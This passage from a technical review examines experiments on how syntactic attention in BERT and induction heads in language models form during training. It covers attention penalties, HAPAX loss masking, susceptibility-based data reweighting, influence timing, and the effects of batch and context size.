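Here L_MLM is the ordinary masked-word loss. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention structure (SAS), and a negative λ rewards it. The maximum runs over all 144 heads because one specialised head is enough to represent a relation. In the runs that suppressed SAS temporarily, λ was 0.001. The penalty can still be large relative to the loss, because a 512-token passage can have about 500 links and γ can be as high as 2. The penalty can therefore reach about 1, while the masked-word loss of a trained model is below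 2.

The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. As described earlier, GLUE tests language understanding and BLiMP tests grammar. Chance performance on BLiMP is 0.50.

| SAS during training | Loss, 100k | GLUE, 100k | BLiMP, 100k | Loss, 300k | BLiMP, 300k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
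| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that SAS is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong if taken literally. The penalised models still had about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance at 100,000 steps, and about half at 300,000. The gap of 0.07 at 100,000 steps is also only about twice its standard error. A penalty discourages SAS but doesn't rule it out, so the remaining ability might come from leftover SAS or from another mechanism. Near the end of their paper, they write that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

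SAS, or something that the penalty suppresses along with it, still seems necessary for the capabilities onset, the abrupt rise in BLiMP accuracy that ordinary BERT goes through, and for the full level of grammatical ability. The penalised models showed no clear capabilities onset. When the researchers made SAS form earlier or later, the rise in BLiMP accuracy still came after it.

The second row shows that rewarding SAS damaged the loss and GLUE scores far more than penalising it did, but left BLiMP accuracy at 0.74. The penalised models were better at predicting words than the rewarded models, but worse at grammar. This is evidence against the idea that any interference with attention harms grammar, since general damage to the network would have worsened word prediction and grammar together.

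The same row shows that extra SAS is not sufficient for better grammar, and that forcing it raises the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. At the higher loss, the model gives the correct word a little over half the probability it otherwise would, in geometric mean. The reward helped at first, since the loss fell sooner than in ordinary BERT. BLiMP accuracy began to rise before SAS had levelled off in these runs, so Chen and colleagues suggest that grammar needs only a certain amount of SAS. But a large attention weight does not necessarily move much information, so some of the extra SAS may have been of no use to the model.

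### A loss transition without the structure

In ordinary BERT, the loss drops steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps as SAS forms. When SAS is penalised throughout training, the loss curve instead breaks at about 6,000 steps and then declines more gradually, so a loss transition does not require SAS. Because of the sign problem in the dating formula, the break may mark the end of the drop, but even then the drop comes well before SAS would normally have formed. The learning rate was still warming up until step 10,000, so the exact timing of the break may depend on the learning-rate schedule.

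Chen and colleagues think that the penalised model learns an alternative strategy that relies more on the general content of a passage than on the words next to the gap. As evidence, they tested how well the model filled a gap when it could see only a fragment of text. Its performance improved on the longest fragments before shorter ones, whereas ordinary BERT seemed to improve on all lengths together. The penalised model's attention was also harder to predict from distance and no longer went mostly to nearby words.

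If the alternative strategy and SAS compete, a short delay to SAS might help the model learn both. Penalising SAS for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps than ordinary BERT, 1.75 against 1.77. SAS then formed earlier than in ordinary BERT, with a larger jump in the unlabeled attachment score. But the researchers chose 3,000 steps from several release times because it gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, so this comparison favours it. By 300,000 steps the two losses were equal, though the two kinds of model still differed somewhat in their predictions.

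When Chen and colleagues released the penalty later, the jump in SAS became weaker and eventually disappeared. Models released in the middle of the transition near 6,000 steps did worse on every measure than models released before or after it. The pattern was similar when each model trained for 50,000 steps after its release. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can't go through the alternative transition first and the SAS transition afterwards. The experiments support this for runs of this length, but the models might have recovered later.

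### What else the penalty changes

Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so penalising attention between them also penalises attention to nearby words, and the penalised models did attend less to nearby words. Many BLiMP items depend on word order within a short phrase, so this reduction could have lowered the score even if specialised grammatical heads had no particular role.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention may affect some entangled factor. They reply that the penalty targets grammatical links specifically, and that BLiMP accuracy rises after SAS forms, whenever that happens. But changing the timing of SAS probably also changes the timing of attention to nearby words, so that evidence can't separate their effects. A control experiment could penalise attention between equally many pairs of words at the same distances but with no grammatical link. If BLiMP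 accuracy fell as much as before, the cause would be the loss of nearby attention. If it stayed near 0.74, the case for SAS would be much stronger.

The penalty also changes the training objective. Its gradient reaches every weight that influences attention, including the embeddings and the MLPs of earlier layers, and switching it off midway changes the objective abruptly. That abrupt change may partly explain the harm from releasing the penalty near 6,000 steps. Researchers can avoid this side effect by leaving the attention weights alone and instead removing the training signal that favours the structure, for instance by masking the loss on the tokens that the structure helps to predict.

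## Interventions on the training data and the loss

Induction heads form because predicting repeated text lowers the loss. Researchers can change the loss function or the training data, rather than the heads themselves, and check whether the heads and the loss transition still appear.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, turned to this approach after failing to suppress induction heads directly. They first penalised the prefix-matching score, much as Chen and colleagues had penalised syntactic attention in BERT. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model avoided the pattern there but kept copying in ordinary text. When they computed it on the training text, the score fell, but the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the penalised one. A penalty can therefore lower a structural measure without removing the function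 that the measure is meant to track. They also reset every head whose score passed 0.3 in a 160-million-parameter model, but the model ended up with three times the usual number of induction heads. When they reset the optimiser's state for those heads as well, training stalled.

Changing the loss has side effects too. Excluding a token from the loss removes that token's training signal for every mechanism that helps predict it, not only the one under study. The model also has fewer tokens to learn from, and they are no longer a representative sample of the text. Because the training losses cover different tokens, researchers have to compare the models on the same unmodified text.

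### HAPAX: removing the reward for copying

The method that worked is HAPAX, named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It drops a token from the loss if the token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the text. In "the cat sat while the cat ate", with one token per word, it drops only the second "cat", because "the cat" has already appeared. The second "the" stays in the loss because "while the" is new. Dropped tokens remain in the model's input as context.

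The loss also includes "ate", where an induction head would wrongly predict "sat". At any position that still counts toward the loss, copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token gives the wrong answer. HAPAX therefore stops rewarding correct copying but still penalizes incorrect copying. A more neutral rule would drop every position where the current token has occurred before, whatever follows it, but this would exclude much more of the text from the loss.

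Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters each, one ordinary and one HAPAX, for 19,900 steps using the settings of the public Pythia models. HAPAX excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%) from the loss. It averages the loss over the remaining tokens, so each of them counted about 1.46 times as much as in the ordinary model.

In the copying test, the models saw 25 random tokens, then the first 24 of them again, and had to predict the remaining one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A third model, trained for 5,000 steps, tested whether having fewer tokens to learn from was enough to cause this difference. Its training dropped as many tokens from each text as HAPAX did, but at random.

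| Model at step 5,000 | Copying accuracy | Loss on unmodified text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens dropped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

So the choice of tokens matters far more than their number. But HAPAX does not eliminate copying. If the ordinary model stayed near 94%, the final 66% gap means the HAPAX model recovered from 13% to about 30%.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, most of them in a sudden spike early in training. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Many of the HAPAX heads that still matched prefixes did not copy, as one would expect from a loss that penalizes copying. Among the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary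 model.

Some prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the fourth-layer output of the ordinary model at step 5,000, which contains previous-token information, and inserted it into the same model at random initialisation. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most also ranked among the best prefix matchers at the end of ordinary training. Some heads seem to have a slight tendency to match prefixes before training rewards copying.

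### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Some tasks require a model to use context without copying from it. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to work out the task from the examples and then produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive. They tested 34 of them with five examples each. Some tasks, such as classifying sentiment, have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version in which none of the examples had the correct answer.

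| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Judging whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
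| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

HAPAX did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks whose answers were in the prompt. For example, it picked the first of three listed words 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. On abstractive tasks, it did about as well as the ordinary model in the standard version and better when the answer was excluded.

The second version probably overstates HAPAX's ability. If a task has only two labels, excluding the correct one leaves five examples that all show the wrong label, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage even if it has not understood the task. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 29% on sentiment in the standard version and 87% when the answer was excluded, which looks like avoidance of repetition. The fairest comparison is on the twelve tasks covering word forms,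 word meanings and translation, where excluding the answer hardly changes either model's score. The difference between the models was significant on eight of these tasks, and HAPAX did better on all eight.

The HAPAX model also learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. In two additional pairs of runs with different seeds, when the answer was excluded, both models scored below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. The in-context learning score of the ordinary models had already peaked at step 1,600. The HAPAX models improved at the same time as the ordinary models without the copying transition, which is evidence against the idea that this transition has to happen first, although the order in the ordinary models would fit that idea.

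Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples illustrate, still formed under HAPAX. Removing them hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

### What the in-context learning score measures

The in-context learning score, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, jumped early in the ordinary model. Under HAPAX it stayed near zero and then became negative. The HAPAX model did well on abstractive tasks, but this score would suggest that it used its context badly. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the 500th token offers more chances to copy than the 50th, because repeated pairs become more common as the earlier text grows.

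Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither of the two tokens. The sudden jump in the ordinary model's score disappeared, and the score was no longer significantly different from the HAPAX model's. They conclude that the usual score mainly reflects copying.

Their filtered score has its own bias, because it leaves out the positions where copying succeeds but keeps those where copying makes the prediction worse, like the first "Mrs Potter" in the example from Olsson and colleagues. If a model copies a lot, the score counts only the harm from copying. It is good evidence that copying produced the jump, but it isn't a neutral measure of everything else a model learns from context.

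### What is left of the induction hypothesis

HAPAX weakens the broadest claim in Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis, that the transition marks the origin of in-context learning in general. Models can learn to infer a task from examples at the usual time without induction heads forming suddenly. The result also weakens the argument that induction heads must account for most in-context learning. That argument relies on the fact that most of the in-context learning score appears when the heads form, but the score mainly measures copying.

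HAPAX adds causal evidence for the link between copying, induction heads and the early loss transition. When training no longer rewards copying, the spike in prefix matching and the usual drop in the loss disappear. This also counts against the main rival explanation, that many mechanisms combining heads across layers appear at once. HAPAX keeps more than two thirds of the tokens in the loss, so training would still reward mechanisms unrelated to copying. If those mechanisms caused much of the transition, part of it should have remained.

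HAPAX can't show whether the structure or the loss changes first, because it removes the training signal that drives both changes. It also doesn't rule out that induction heads contribute to abstractive tasks, since the HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and some ability to copy, which might be enough to help.

Şahin and colleagues tried to close this gap with a stricter version that also drops near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It cut copying accuracy by 89% but dropped 52.5% of the tokens, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. The model still matched the ordinary one at naming capitals, with 29% accuracy. The researchers ran no control that dropped the same number of tokens at random, so the lower average could come from less copying or from less training on everything else.

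The main comparison uses one seed. Two additional seeds gave the same pattern, but on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. The random-token control stopped at step 5,000, before most of the abstractive learning. Absolute accuracy is low on many tasks, including translation, so the results are weak evidence about harder tasks that only more capable models can learn.

### Calculating which tokens to reweight

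HAPAX uses a hand-written rule. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) instead calculates which tokens to reweight from the susceptibilities of a trained model. A susceptibility is how much a measurement inside the model would change if one kind of token counted slightly more in training.

They estimate it without retraining. As in estimating the local learning coefficient, they let the weights wander near a trained solution, but they move the weights of one attention head at a time. They record how the overall loss and the loss on a particular token vary together. With φ for the rise in overall loss caused by moving that head's weights, ℓ for the loss on the token and L for the overall loss, the susceptibility is

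χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

If μ is a list of internal measurements and h a list of data weights, a small change in the weights has the effect

dμ = χ · dh

To choose the data weights, they reverse this relation:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ_target

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the weights that produces the desired effect, or comes as close as possible. Suppose, for example, that a measurement rises by 2 for each unit of extra weight on repeated tokens and by 1 for each unit on word endings. To raise it by 1, the formula adds 0.4 units to repeated tokens and 0.2 to word endings, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. The squares of these changes sum to 0.20, whereas using repeated tokens alone would take 0.5 units, with a square of 0.25.

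Wang and Murfet applied this to the small two-layer architecture that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Earlier research had found a direction in the susceptibilities that separates repeated token pairs from other tokens, and induction heads from the rest of the model. Under the formula, the way to target that pattern of heads is to reweight tokens along the matching direction in the data. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the most strongly induction-related tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training, and trained four models for each setting.

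| Weight on induction tokens | Effect on the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed, and susceptibility to induction patterns was about ten times lower |
| 1 | One induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores, and often with three induction heads |

The scores of previous-token heads changed similarly. These heads begin to form before induction is possible, but this result suggests that part of their later growth depends on the reward for induction. Wang and Murfet describe suppression as delaying or preventing the circuit, but they tested only complete removal of the reward. A weight of 0.5 would test delay better.

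Reweighting with a weight of 0 had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The unmodified models had the lowest loss on the original mix of text. Even a weight of 4 made the loss worse despite producing more induction heads, so having more structure, formed earlier, doesn't guarantee a better model. The loss curves mostly separated at about the time when the circuit normally forms, though the curve for a weight of 4 separated sooner.

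The equation holds only for very small changes, and multiplying a token's loss by 0 or 4 is a large one. A second experiment shows that the equation's predictions can then be partly wrong. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules equally well, one requiring correct nesting and the other requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On strings where the rules disagree, the models followed the nesting rule 31% of the time on average. One calculated change to the data lowered this to 0.4%, as intended, and another raised it to 50%. But the second change worked by making the nesting solution simpler, whereas the calculation had predicted that it would make the counting solution more complex.

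Estimating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet did not compare the resulting weights with a simple rule such as reweighting every repeated pair, and the success of HAPAX suggests that such a rule might work nearly as well. The calculation would be more useful when nobody knows how to identify the tokens relevant to a structure.

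### Whether timing matters

Both interventions lasted the whole run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, asked whether an example's effect changes during training. They measured influence, which is how much the loss on one example would change if another were given more weight.

Their theory treats a transition as a shift between two kinds of solution, U and V. During the shift, the covariance between the losses on examples i and j includes the term

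π_U · π_V · (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V) · (μⱼ,U − μⱼ,V)

where π_U and π_V are the probabilities of the two solutions, and μᵢ,U is the average loss on example i under U. The term is largest when the solutions are equally likely and both examples have very different losses under them. Influence should therefore often peak during a transition, and it can change sign.

Lee and colleagues checked this in a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. At first, learning about dogs helps the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network has to separate mammals from birds, learning about dogs makes sparrows harder to learn. Removing the dog example for only 100 epochs had the largest effects at the times their measure predicted.

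They then trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 for a single period of 500 steps. The starting weights and data order were the same in every run. (The paper counts five such runs but lists six periods.)

| Start of the 500-step period | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed them or prevented stable heads |
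| Step 2,000 | Little effect on when they formed |
| Step 3,000 or later | Sped them up, most clearly from steps 4,000 and 5,000 |

Induction heads formed near step 7,000 without extra weight, but as early as step 5,000 with it. The extra weight helped only in periods when the losses on different induction tokens had begun to fall together.

With only one run per period, chance could explain some of these differences. The experiment also had no control that gave extra weight to random tokens, so any early disturbance might have caused a delay. The early harm is more puzzling because, in Wang and Murfet's models, a weight of 4 sped up induction when it was applied from the first step and kept in place. The later benefit may outweigh the early harm, or switching the weight back at step 500 may itself disrupt learning.

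### Whether it matters where the examples come from

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that useful examples from any period work. They also used influence, but calculated each training example's effect on a particular attention head:

influence = −∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences, ℓ is the loss on the training example, and H describes the curvature of the loss. All derivatives are with respect to the head's own weights. A positive value means giving the example more weight should strengthen the head.

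Researchers ranked the training examples that four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, saw while their induction heads were forming. The most influential 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Removing about the top 10% of examples delayed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all cases, so these examples mainly affect timing.

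The influential examples were spread evenly through the training data. To test whether their original position mattered, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced those at steps 1,400–1,500 with influential examples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three sets worked better than random replacements. The induction score also kept rising when they excluded 95% of the window's examples from the loss. They conclude that induction heads depend on a steady accumulation of training signal, and that no particular group of examples triggers them.

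The experiments are compatible because they changed different things. Lee and colleagues changed when the model received extra training on induction. Chen, Luo and Pan changed where in the training data the examples came from, but always inserted them in the same window. An example from step 1,900 can be useful at step 1,400 even if the model could not have benefited from it at step 100. The even spread is also unsurprising. The Pythia training data are shuffled, so repetitive documents should be about equally common throughout.

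Steady accumulation is harder to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' results. If only the total amount of useful training mattered, extra induction training at the start should not cause a delay. Chen, Luo and Pan's duplication experiments don't test this, because they added the extra examples shortly before or during the rise in the induction score. For the 14-million-parameter model, they added 100,000 examples at step 900, about 98 steps' worth of training, and the head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Inserting the same examples at steps 0, 500, 900 and 1,400, with several seeds and random controls, would show whether accumulation is a sufficient explanation.

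They also report that the in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of induction heads, and present this as causal evidence that those heads support in-context learning. After HAPAX, their result supports only the narrower claim that examples which strengthen induction heads also improve copying in ordinary text, since the score mainly measures copying. The result doesn't extend to abstractive tasks, which they did not test.

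### Batch size, context length and repetition

As Aoyama and Wilcox had found, the date of the transition also depends on the batch size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes B (the number of texts per update) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per text). They fitted straight line segments to each model's highest prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the onset. The number of updates U before the onset roughly follows

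U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying by the B · C tokens in each update gives the number of training tokens:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

For batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the formula puts the onset at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, it puts the onset at about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. With larger batches, the onset therefore comes after fewer updates but more tokens.

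| Change | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context size | 35% fewer | 30% more |

Model size made no significant difference, even when they included public models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this partly reflects how Aoyama and colleagues calculated them. Both numbers are a number of updates multiplied by B · C, which varies from about 500 to 2 million, so even a poor prediction of the updates could produce a high correlation. Their main experiments varied the batch size at one context size and the context size at one batch size, so the formula has been tested less on other combinations. Three seeds for each of six combinations gave similar onsets.

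Besides affecting the onset, longer contexts made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply. No induction heads formed when the context was 16 tokens or fewer. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately. They kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected training passages to vary the proportion that contained a repeated pair.

More repetition made the score rise more steeply (a rank correlation of 0.93) and reach a higher level. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Onset tended to be earlier with more repetition (a correlation of −0.64), but this was not significant, and the experiment had too few settings to rule out a real effect of that size. In further experiments with partly artificial text, whether induction heads formed depended strongly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably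 the first token of a pair predicted the second.

These results raise the possibility that, in the experiments where extra weight on repeated tokens seemed to speed up induction, the weight may have made induction grow faster without making it start earlier. Suppose the prefix-matching score starts rising at step 3,000 in two runs but rises twice as steeply in one. If the slower run reaches 0.5 at step 7,000, the faster one reaches it at step 5,000. To tell an earlier start from faster growth, Wang and Murfet, and Lee and colleagues, would need to report the onset and the slope separately for each run.
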